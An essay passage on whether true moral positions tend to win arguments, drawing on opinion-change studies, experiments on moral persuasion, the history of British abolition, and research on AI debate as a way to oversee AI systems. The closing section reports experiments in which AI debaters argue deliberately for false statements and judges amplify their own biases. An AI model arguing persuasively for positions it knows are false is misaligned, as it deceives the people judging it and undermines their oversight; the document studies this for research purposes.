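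The commenter probably underestimates how much moral philosophers agree about, but ethics does differ from mathematics. People who doubt an axiom of mathematics can still agree about what follows from it, which is most of what mathematicians argue about, and a computer can check the proof. The equivalent in ethics would be a debate about whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed pork *if* a pig's pain matters as much as a person's. Hardly anyone would debate that, because people disagree about whether a pig's pain does matter that much. The comparison with mathematics therefore refutes the claim that intuitions can't be evidence for anything, but it gives us no reason to think that moral intuitions in particular are right more often than not.

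### Easy cases

Sampson's best example of a secure moral claim is that it is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides. He compares the arguments of error theorists, who deny all such claims, with Zeno's argument that nothing moves, because moving anywhere would mean completing infinitely many tasks, which nobody can do. Most people can't say exactly where Zeno went wrong, but they are reasonably surer that cars move than that all his premises are true. In the same way, Sampson thinks, we should be surer that the burning is wrong than of any abstract premise about the nature of moral facts. He answers debunkers similarly, arguing that if people are prone to error, this should reduce our confidence in complicated philosophical arguments more than in the claim about burning.

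People agree about a very large number of moral cases, and if a judge gets these cases right, debaters have many true premises to argue from. This is the best reason to expect true moral positions to have some advantage, especially over extreme views, such as that everything is permitted.

In a debate about a hard case, both sides usually agree on the easy ones. Someone who defends eating pork, for example, also thinks it wrong to set fire to a cat for fun. His opponent can argue that, to be consistent, he should also object to making pigs suffer, but he will name a difference, perhaps that he doesn't enjoy the pig's suffering or that the farmer causes it. Easy intuitions can therefore help with hard questions, but they have less influence with each comparison the judge has to accept.

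Nearly everyone who discusses a case can also find it easy and still get it wrong. According to Sherman, the philosopher David Killoren suggested that most people throughout history whose judgment we should respect as much as our own had intuitions in favour of slavery. If so, a debate about slavery before typical judges from the past would have favoured the false side. Sherman doubts that this was the majority view, because the opinions that reach us from the past come mainly from powerful people, who were also the most likely to profit from slavery. Where slavery was common, slaves often made up most of the population. A jury of planters and a jury of their slaves could have heard the same speeches and reached opposite verdicts.

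## Evidence from opinion change and moral history

If true moral positions win arguments more often than false ones, a society that argues freely should slowly move towards them. Nobody can check this directly without first settling which positions are true. But pollsters have asked the same moral questions for decades, so researchers can see which answers gained supporters and what those answers had in common.

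### Why some opinions gain ground

In 2019, Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and three colleagues analysed US polls on 74 moral issues. Nautilus reported that the polls ran from 1972 to 2016, and that opinion moved towards whichever side had the stronger connection to arguments about harm and fairness. The bigger that side's advantage in those arguments, the faster opinion moved, among both liberals and conservatives. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says opinion on same-sex marriage changed fast because its supporters argue from fairness and its opponents from authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

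*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) describes a later version of the argument advantage measure that also counts arguments about violence and liberty. A participant answers a moral question yes or no, then ticks the stock arguments that apply to her answer, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and those she would expect an opponent to choose. If she ticks harm and fairness for "yes" but only liberty for "no", then "yes" has two of the four kinds of argument and "no" has one, which gives "yes" an advantage of 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The researchers average this over about a hundred people per question. Liberals and conservatives give almost the same ratings (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people seem able to report which arguments suit a position even when they reject it.

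The explanation comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. In surveys, nearly everyone says that harm, fairness and liberty matter, but mainly conservatives say that loyalty, authority and purity do. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) build a model on this difference in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. In the model, people occasionally hear an argument for an opinion they don't hold. Conservatives are equally easy to persuade in either direction, while liberals are easier to persuade towards the opinion with the argument advantage than away from it.

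Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 liberals and 10,000 conservatives, and that half of each group supports same-sex marriage. In each round, everyone hears an argument from one randomly chosen person. An argument for the other side converts 10% of those who hear it, except that arguments against same-sex marriage convert only 5% of liberals. In the first round, 2,500 liberal opponents hear an argument in favour and 250 of them switch, while 2,500 liberal supporters hear an argument against and 125 switch, so liberals gain a net 125 supporters. Among conservatives, 250 people switch each way. By the second round, supporters slightly outnumber opponents nationally, so conservatives hear more arguments in favour, and about 6 more of them become supporters than opponents. Conservative opinion follows liberal opinion even though conservatives find both sides' arguments equally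 persuasive.

### How well the theory predicts

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested whether the theory could forecast opinion. They first forecast American opinion in 2018 on 63 issues as if it were still 2010. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change and 5.3 for extending each issue's past trend. This is a good result, but people rated the arguments long after 2010, and their ratings may partly reflect which side was already winning.

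The researchers then published forecasts before seeing the next survey, which is a much better test. They got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 issues. But their typical error was 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change, and extending past trends did just as well. The pandemic had forced the survey to change its methods, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Leaving out 14 issues connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the US Capitol raised the share with the right direction to 76%, but the researchers chose to do this after seeing the results, so the 68% figure is safer.

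The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantage and opinion change had a correlation of 0.63, so the theory accounts for about 40% of the variation in opinion change between issues. The table lists some of the theory's successes and failures. If the odds of supporting an opinion rose by 90% over ten years, support would grow from 20% to about 32%.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in the odds of support per decade |
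|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +90% |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +43% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −32% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −21% |
| Convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one | 0.31 | −6% |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | −0.28 | +15% |

The first three opinions moved as the theory predicts, and the last three moved the other way. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the theory failed on immigrants' rights because rising immigration gave people practical worries that moral arguments don't capture. The last row is a bigger problem for the idea that truth has an advantage, because few philosophers would consider it progress that approval of beating children grew in the 35 countries with data.

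### From a position effect to a truth advantage

Polls can't show that arguments caused these changes, because richer or better educated countries might have moved in the same direction anyway. An experiment gives more direct evidence. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 Americans about their values and then about nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. The participants then read short moral arguments. Arguments that appealed to care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, whereas those that appealed to loyalty, authority and respect for tradition moved only conservatives. Participants' values were a better predictor of which arguments moved them than their political affiliation was. Earlier experiments on different kinds of moral argument had mixed results, so one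 study of this size doesn't settle how people respond to them.

If the finding holds up, it is evidence of a position effect, which Strimling calls "a built-in moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. It would help any speaker whose position suits arguments about care and fairness. This is a truth advantage only if true positions are usually the ones that those arguments support best. Someone who thinks that harm, fairness and liberty are all that matter morally has good reason to believe this. But someone who thinks that people also have duties to God, their country or their parents will say that liberals ignore half of the relevant considerations and move everyone else's opinions toward their own. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues describe the process in similar terms in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology*,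 where they attribute the drift to liberals' "refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments".

If half the population responded to every kind of argument and the other half only to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, the same model would predict that the whole country moves towards obedience and tradition.

A defender of the truth advantage could reply that there is a reason some arguments appeal to everyone. Conservatives agree that cruelty and unfairness are bad, so a speaker who argues from these uses premises that both sides accept, while one who argues from purity relies on a contested intuition. I think this is a real structural advantage, because it comes from the content of the position. But premises that everyone shares may still leave something out. People can agree that only harm matters and still disagree about who can be harmed, as they do about abortion.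 And knowing that someone ticked "harm" on a list doesn't tell us whether their argument is sound.

If discussion moved people towards the truth, those who discuss politics more should tend to hold truer opinions, whatever their politics. Eriksson and colleagues looked at this in two American surveys, with 17,653 and 4,395 respondents. Liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal opinions than liberals who seldom did, especially on issues with a large argument advantage. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. This is roughly what the model predicts. If discussion simply helped people find the truth, this pattern would be surprising, unless only liberals could benefit from discussion. The data are also compatible with committed liberals enjoying political discussion more.

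### Using harm as a tactic

People may also appeal to harm because such appeals persuade. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies of views on abortion and the decriminalisation of sex work, conducted by the psychologist Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues with 3,431 American participants. Supporters and opponents both said that harm was very important to their views, but participants' general concern about harm did not predict which side they took. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition.

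In two of the studies, participants read that decriminalising sex work would either increase or reduce harm. Opponents of decriminalisation who read that it would increase harm rated harm as highly important to their position, while those who read that it would reduce harm played harm down and put more weight on other concerns. In two further studies, Republicans and Democrats both thought that arguments about harm would persuade their political opponents more than arguments about purity or fairness would.

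This makes a winning argument a less reliable sign of what the speaker believes, or even of what her position is based on. An opponent of sex work who cares about purity can learn to talk about trafficking. If every side learns to do this, positions that reduce harm should lose some of their advantage, at least until somebody checks the claims. Checking is often possible, because questions such as whether a law makes sex workers safer are largely factual. A speaker who raises such a question for tactical reasons can still be right, so judges who hear rival claims about harm should ask for evidence and pay less attention to the speaker's motives.

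### Do moral arguments change what people do?

People can agree with a moral argument in class without acting on it afterwards. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students to read an article by James Rachels, who argues that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong because it causes pain without a good enough reason. The others read an argument for giving to charity. Both groups then discussed their topic for 50 minutes.

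The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In the group that studied meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Students could also watch a related video, so the written argument may not explain the whole effect. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, cite a successful replication and call it remarkable that studying a moral argument led to any reduction at all. That seems fair, since habit, price and taste usually make diets hard to change.

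Several laboratories have run similar experiments on charitable giving. Participants read either a philosophical argument for helping the global poor, a text on another topic, or nothing, then say how much of a possible bonus they would donate. In some versions, another group reads a story about a child whom a charity helped. According to Kumar and May, people who read an argument pledged slightly more than people who read no moral argument, especially if the argument was as engaging as a story.

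These experiments show that arguments can change conduct, but not whether good arguments do so more than bad ones. The comparison groups read about something else, or nothing, rather than an equally careful defence of eating meat or of keeping the money. A clever essay in favour of eating meat might have raised meat purchases by seven points. To measure a truth advantage, researchers would need at least three groups: one reading the best case for a position, one reading the best case against it, and one reading neither. Even then, they could compare only how far each side moved people, and would have to decide separately which side was right.

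Long exposure to moral arguments also seems to do little for conduct in general. Schwitzgebel and others compared professors of ethics with other academics and found them no more likely to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. Eating meat is the one clear exception. Kumar and May reply that ethicists spend most of their time on public policy rather than questions like returning library books, and that their training makes them good at rationalising. The first point is reasonable, but the second is a problem for the view that skill in argument helps people find the truth, since the most skilled arguers may also be the best at defending whatever they already want to do.

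### Convergence on liberal values

Over centuries, the changes have been much larger than a few percentage points. In 2016 Michael Huemer, the philosopher who doubted that simplicity is a sign of truth in philosophy, argued that the long-run direction of moral change is evidence for moral realism. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individuals and opposition to needless violence and coercion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

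1. Over many centuries, and in many parts of the world, societies have become more liberal. They have abolished slavery, given women the vote, and turned against torture and wars of conquest.
2. The trend has lasted too long and spread too far to be a coincidence.
3. People who trace moral beliefs to genes and culture struggle to explain it. Human genes have changed too little in that time, and an appeal to culture doesn't tell us why so many cultures changed in the same direction.
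4. Realists can explain it. Some people see past the prejudices of their time and recognise a moral truth, they persuade others, and the next generation starts from a better position.
5. So liberal values are probably true.

If Huemer is right, true moral positions have been winning arguments over the course of history, and prejudices such as those of slaveholders gradually give way even when most of the people judging the arguments share them at the start.

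Jeroen Hopster replied in 2020 that people who reject moral realism can explain the trend at least as well. He offers several explanations that work together. Children absorb the values of the society around them, so a change tends to continue once it has begun. Countries have adopted similar technologies and economies, which may encourage similar values. People learn from disasters such as wars, and they notice and remove inconsistencies in their moral views. Finally, strangers who trade and live together in a connected world need to cooperate, and norms of equality and non-violence help them do so.

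Hopster includes consistency among his explanations because it doesn't require independent moral truths. A man who already objects to the enslavement of his own people can extend the objection to others, as Lincoln urged slaveholders to do, whether or not there is a moral fact for him to discover. Each of Hopster's explanations also offers some explanation of when moral change happened. Slavery existed for thousands of years and then became illegal almost everywhere within about two centuries, the same period in which industry and global trade transformed most economies. Huemer can say that moral insight builds up slowly and then spreads fast, as scientific knowledge did, but he still has to explain why it began to spread quickly when it did.

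Countries also came to abolition far from independently. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other states to give up the slave trade, and colonial powers wrote laws for much of the world. A country that copies another or is coerced by it adds little evidence, so twenty abolitions may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

The survey data support Huemer's premise that societies are moving together, at least in recent decades. When Strimling and colleagues randomly split their societies into two groups 300 times, the two groups' patterns of change always resembled each other, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. But their theory also suggests another rival to Huemer's explanation. If everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, but only some people respond to other moral arguments, opinion will drift the same way in every country that allows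 discussion, whether or not liberal values are true. Huemer would have to add that everyone responds to harm and fairness *because* they matter morally. That may be true, but natural selection could also explain the response.

### What argument did for abolition

British abolition is probably the best evidence for the view that moral argument changes history. In 1787 a small group in London, most of them Quakers, formed a committee against the slave trade. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and many families stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Slaves were then among Britain's most profitable forms of property, so self-interest alone doesn't seem to explain abolition.

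The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examined the episode in a 2014 lecture and concluded that "pure moral argument" was not enough. Arguments against slavery were old by 1787, and slaveholders had answers to them, some from the Bible. Anderson thinks that people who hold power over others are especially bad at judging what they owe them, because they have an interest in the answer and rarely have to listen to the people they wrong. Abolitionists therefore also relied on what she calls contention, which includes petitions, boycotts and open resistance. The slaves' own revolts mattered too, because they made it difficult to keep claiming that slaves were content. Tens of thousands rose in Jamaica at the end of 1831, burning plantations, and Parliament voted for emancipation less than two years later.

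Anderson does give argument a role, saying that people use it "to find better alternatives to entrenched customs". But she also treats emancipation partly as an experiment in living, a practical trial of a different way to organise society. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would not work, and after emancipation everybody could check that prediction against what freed people did. People can use argument to work out what a trial would have to show, but they still have to carry it out.

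Other philosophers emphasize different factors. Nigel Pleasants thinks the availability of wage labour as an alternative to slavery was a key factor. Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that critics had made the main arguments against slavery, duelling and foot-binding long before those practices ended, so the arguments can't explain the timing. Agnes Tam, quoted in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden 2024), credits the abolitionists with giving Britons reasons to redefine British honour. If Tam is right, the true side won partly by appealing to national pride, a kind of argument that draws on loyalty rather than harm or fairness and could just as easily have supported an imperial war.

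The terms of the settlement also suggest who was persuaded. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and paid the slaves nothing. It also made most former slaves work for their old masters as unpaid "apprentices" for much of the week until 1838. Argument and agitation had won over a large part of the British public, but not most planters, who had the strongest interest in not being convinced. In 1833, abolitionists would have won a debate before the British public, which controlled Parliament, and lost one before the planters.

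### Does reasoning cause moral progress?

Kumar and May think that philosophers such as Appiah treat arguments too much like written texts that people either accept or reject on first reading. Reasoning can take years, and much of it is unconscious or happens in conversation. Their main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. She argued with strangers on Twitter for years. Some of them became friends and pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs, and in 2012 she left the church. Phelps-Roper says she needed their friendliness to listen, but might never have changed her mind without their arguments.

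Kumar and May also count Pleasants's point about wage labour as part of moral reasoning. On their view, the existence of a workable alternative is a premise in the argument, because it removes the objection that society can't manage without the old practice. Good plant-based food similarly strengthens the argument for vegetarianism. This is a sensible correction, since hardly anyone decides a moral question without considering the consequences. But it also makes their thesis easier to defend, because if wage labour, vegan restaurants and the example of one's neighbours are all part of moral reasoning, very few rival explanations of moral change are left.

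Rehren and Blunden ask what evidence there is that reasoning causes moral progress directly, by changing the minds of enough individuals to change a society. They mainly challenge Kumar and Campbell's claim that people who learn new facts then improve their moral views through consistency reasoning. They conclude that "we have no idea" whether the claim is right.

Rehren and Blunden first question the psychological evidence. Kumar and Campbell rely on order effects in the trolley cases, which they take as a sign that people are trying to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for these effects, and that the average shift in one such experiment was half a point on a seven-point scale. Going from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust requires a much larger shift. Small shifts might add up over a lifetime, but only if people reason about moral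 questions often and the changes last, and no one has followed the same people long enough to find out. The single-counterexample experiment had larger effects but followed people for only a few hours.

To show that better information led to better moral beliefs, a historian would need to know that the same people acquired both, that the information came first, and that nothing else caused both. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 400 learn from a newspaper how slave ships work and 400 turn against slavery. These could be the same 400 people, or the second group could be almost entirely different people who were following a popular preacher. The totals would be the same either way. Rising prosperity could also have given people both the leisure to read newspapers and the security to care about strangers. Polls that would settle these questions don't exist for the eighteenth century.

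Support for gay rights has grown, and researchers explain the change in different ways. Kumar and May think that many people learned that somebody they loved was gay, saw nothing wrong with that person, and reasoned that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. According to Strimling's theory, arguments about fairness and liberty drove the change. Rehren and Blunden cite research suggesting that contact between groups reduces prejudice mostly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by adding knowledge. All three processes could have contributed, and the polls don't show how much each did.

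Kumar and May cite an experiment on charitable giving, which one of them helped to run, to show that arguments can raise donations if they are engaging. Rehren and Blunden, on the other side of the debate, use the same experiment to show that when moral arguments do work, it isn't mainly because they make people reason.

Rehren and Blunden are right that nobody has demonstrated the direct effect. They set aside an indirect effect, in which argument convinces a few people who then change everybody else's views through campaigns, laws or prestige. Abolition looks much more like the indirect effect. A few dozen people with good arguments and a talent for organisation can matter a great deal, but their success also depends on the organisation, and bad causes have talented organisers too.

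Even if reasoning were a powerful cause of moral change, that wouldn't show that it favours true positions. Kumar and May choose uncontroversial examples of progress and look for reasoning behind them. They accept that reasoning can also produce regress, but a list of successes can't show how often it does. In the early twentieth century, for example, many educated reformers argued for sterilising people they considered unfit, partly on the ground that this would prevent suffering. They had statistics and scientific prestige, and their view prevailed for several decades. More than thirty American states passed sterilisation laws, and officials sterilised over 60,000 people.

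## What happens when AI systems debate moral questions

Researchers can have the same two AI models debate a moral question hundreds of times, swap their sides, replace the judge and count the wins. Historical debates can't be repeated this way. Nobody could rerun Britain's debate over the slave trade with the planters and abolitionists arguing each other's positions.

### The proposal and its authors' doubts

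Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debates between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems trained to win answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy. In a first experiment, an AI judge that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But the researchers acknowledged that someone could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether people would be "convincible away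 from initially wrong moral sentiments".

That judge could check pixels with certainty. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a mathematical model of debate in which the answer depends on many small facts and the judge can verify any one of them. Debate leads to the truth if it lasts long enough for a debater to reveal every fact that matters, but a shorter debate can produce a badly wrong answer. As in Betz's model, the guarantee of truth depends on a generous assumption, in this case that the judge knows exactly how each fact bears on the answer. But a judge could learn everything about a pig farm from the debaters and still be unsure whether it is wrong to buy the pork.

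Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who changes her mind when someone points out the bias will reach better verdicts with the debaters' help. But if she enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm them, and her verdicts will get worse. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this threshold an intuition and said it might vary by question, so the same person could judge debates about promises well and debates about animals badly.

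### What later tests found on factual questions

In 2019 AI systems could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, but now they can. Most tests of AI debate have used questions with known answers. Debate has helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it hasn't consistently done better than a judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games for supervising AI. Debate did best, but all four games worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

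The most useful test here is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half the human judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Reading a debate raised the share who picked the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, the share was about half.

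Copies of one model are equally skilled, so a debate between them comes close to measuring a truth advantage. True statements trailed false ones by about 17 percentage points before the debate and led by about 15 afterward (57.6% to 42.4%). The result may still be distorted, because developers train these models to be honest, and a model may argue less well for a statement it takes to be false.

The AI judges show why the starting point matters. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85.3% of the time before reading the debate and 78.9% afterwards. Someone who saw only the final verdicts would calculate a truth advantage of 58 points and think that debate had worked very well, although the same judge would have scored 71 points without it. (The drop was not quite statistically significant.)

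Carro and colleagues also tested something close to the amplifier idea by instructing AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with the true belief, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with the false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. But three other commercial models improved with either belief, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. So debate amplifies some judges' errors and reduces others', and nobody can yet predict which effect it will have on a given judge.

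### An experiment with moral questions

The same group had earlier run what seems to be the only experiment of this kind on moral questions, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Of its 300 questions, 250 were moral or causal scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a personal trainer must decide whether to claim more certifications than he has. In another, a scientist must decide whether to continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

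The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times, told it to take a clear stance, and recorded its most frequent answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. This method measures how stable an answer is, and the researchers call it a fairly weak measure of belief.

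In the main format, both debaters wrote at the same time, for three rounds of about 200 words each. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged each debate twice, with the arguments in a different order. This produced 24 verdicts on each question and 3,480 in all. The table shows how often the model in each row beat the model in each column.

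| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61% | 69% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 56% |

Each model argued both sides equally often, so these figures reflect skill. All four models won more often when they defended the stance they already held, whether they faced an opponent or answered the judge's questions alone. In a second format, the second debater could read the first's argument before replying, and the judge clearly favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings.

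The researchers then gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of the same question. It usually rated the argument against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the models won more often when defending their own views, even though GPT-5-chat usually rated those arguments lower. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. They also take the win rates as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

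### Why this is not a truth advantage

The experiment had no set of correct moral answers to compare its results against. It shows that a model argues more successfully for the views it already expresses, but a model can express false views very consistently. If one model said eating meat was fine and another said it was wrong, each might do better when defending its own view, and truth could explain the advantage of at most one of them.

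The judge's own leanings could also produce the result. On average, 84.5% of the judge's 24 verdicts on a question went to the same stance, whoever was defending it. A judge who tossed a coin each time would score about 58%, because the measure counts whichever stance won more often. The researchers attribute much of this effect to the judge's prior beliefs, but they did not ask the judge for its view before the debates.

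Developers train their models on much of the same text and reward similar behaviour, so the judge and the debaters probably agree about many moral questions. Suppose a debater shares the judge's leaning on 80% of questions, the judge picks the stance it already favours 84.5% of the time, and the arguments make no difference. The debater then wins 0.8 × 84.5% + 0.2 × 15.5%, or about 71%, of the debates in which it defends its own view, and about 29% of the others. It would look far more persuasive when sincere, even though its arguments had no effect. The quality ratings fit this explanation quite well, since they don't indicate that the winning arguments were better, but GPT-5-chat may have had biases of its own.

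Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found that models judging debates on questions that divide people also tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating. One question was whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse him but save four others from paralysis. The five models tested often gave neutral answers when asked directly, but were much more likely to take a side as judges or debaters, even though a tie was allowed.

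The 2025 moral experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Newer models might be more open to argument, or better at defending the views they already hold. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. When Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate research in 2026, the only study of subjective questions they listed was their own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and Kumar, 2026) is the nearest recent work. It tested three models on 2,400 questions, some about values and moral judgment. On questions with reference answers, debate made the models slightly more accurate than a majority vote taken beforehand. It also made them unanimously wrong more often than when each reflected alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. So when several AI judges agree after talking to each other, their agreement may be little better as evidence than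 a single judge's verdict.

### How much skill can matter

An experimenter who ignores differences in debaters' skill can easily conclude that a position is good when only its speaker was. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' opinions on ten policy questions. Ordinary people moved opinion by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by about 8 after an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and the AI systems moved it by about 13. AI had the advantage on all ten policies. If a campaign for a policy used AI and its opponents used champion debaters, the campaign would probably persuade more people whether or not the policy was good.

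The AI systems seem to have won largely by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect speakers of making things up when more of their claims were false.

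Matching the speakers' skill therefore isn't enough to give truth an advantage. Two equally fast debaters could both overwhelm the judge with claims, which would benefit the position with more claims available to support it. An opponent who can point out false claims might prevent this, but the participants in these conversations heard only one side. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had also fallen from about 13 points to 2, so a judge's verdict right after a debate may differ from the one she would give the next year.

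### Separating skill from position

Swapping sides removes the difference in skill. Suppose a position wins 70% of debates when model A defends it against model B, and 60% when B defends it against A. The odds of a win are 7:3 and 3:2, and the natural logarithms of these odds are about 0.85 and 0.41. A simple model assumes that the effects of position and skill add together on this scale:

- When A defends the position, position effect + skill effect = 0.85.
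- When B defends it, position effect − skill effect = 0.41.

The position effect is the average of the two figures, about 0.63, and the skill effect is half the difference between them, about 0.22. Converted back into percentages, these effects mean that the position would win about 65% of debates between equally skilled speakers, and A would beat B about 55.5% of the time when neither position had an advantage. If the figures came from 100 independent debates in each arrangement, the plausible range for the 65% would be about 58% to 71%. The position effect would be fairly clear, but the apparent difference in skill could easily be due to luck.

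Having two models debate a moral position and then swap sides can mismeasure the position effect if models argue better when they are sincere. If both models hold the position, its defender has the benefit of sincerity in both debates, which inflates the measured effect. If model A holds the position and model B rejects it, both are sincere when A defends it and both are insincere after they swap, so equal boosts from sincerity cancel out. Experimenters who want to measure a moral position effect should therefore pair models that disagree about the position.

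Even a perfectly measured position effect has several possible causes. Each row of this invented table adds up to 0.63, and swapping sides can't show which row is correct.

| What is going on | Truth | Judge's prior views | Ease of arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true position wins on its merits | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| The judge agreed with it already | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| A false position is popular and easy to explain | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

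An experimenter can estimate how much the judge's existing views affect the result by asking for a verdict before the debate. If a position wins 65% of debates, but the judge also picks it 65% of the time beforehand, the debate has probably added nothing. Using judges who lean in opposite directions also helps. Giving both sides more time should reduce the advantage of positions that are easier to argue, but positions that suit arguments about harm and fairness may stay easier however long the debate lasts. People disagree about whether that ease is a sign of truth.

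The judge's standards can reverse the result. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated before an AI judge. The empiricist won eight of ten debates under purely logical criteria and all ten under a balanced set, but the supernaturalist won nine of ten under Kantian ethical criteria. The Kantian result is weak because the judge left 73% of the individual exchanges unresolved. Still, the advantage a position has in debate can depend on the judge's criteria as well as the position itself.

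### Calibrating on cases that everyone agrees about

Questions on which nearly everyone agrees are the closest thing ethics has to an answer key. MoralChoice, which supplied many of the questions in the 2025 experiment, contains 687 scenarios with a fairly clear answer and 680 without one.

Researchers could run debates on moral questions with clear, agreed answers, using equally skilled AI systems that swap sides between rounds. If the agreed answer won 75% of the time, that would be a truth advantage of 50 points (75% minus 25%) on those questions, and researchers could hope for a similar advantage on questions without agreed answers.

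Irving and Askell say, however, that in a good test of debate the false answer should be plausible and the judge shouldn't know the true one in advance. "Should a trainer lie about his certifications?" meets neither condition. An AI judge that weighs the arguments carefully and one that ignores them and repeats what most people think might both score 95% on cases where people agree. On a question that splits people evenly, the second judge's verdicts would be worthless, and no one could tell that from its score.

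Cases that people agree on also tend to be easy, usually because all the important considerations point the same way. In contested cases, duties conflict, and a judge who is good at recognising duties may not be good at weighing them. Irving and Askell say experiments still have to establish whether judging ability carries over from one domain to another.

Researchers could test whether a judge merely follows popular opinion by using questions with different levels of public agreement. Suppose the majority's answer wins 95% of debates when nearly everyone accepts it, 75% when three-quarters of people do, and 50% when people are evenly split. The judge may then be tracking popularity, and its success on widely agreed questions would not show how well it judges contested ones. It would be more encouraging if, on widely agreed questions, debate regularly led judges who started with the wrong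 answer to the right one, as it did with human judges on science questions.

Another approach uses contested questions where people agree on part of the answer. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 made-up CVs, using typically white names on some and typically African American names on others. The name affected how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether debate makes judges treat otherwise identical applicants more equally. This test covers only one kind of error, and a judge who rejected every applicant would pass it.

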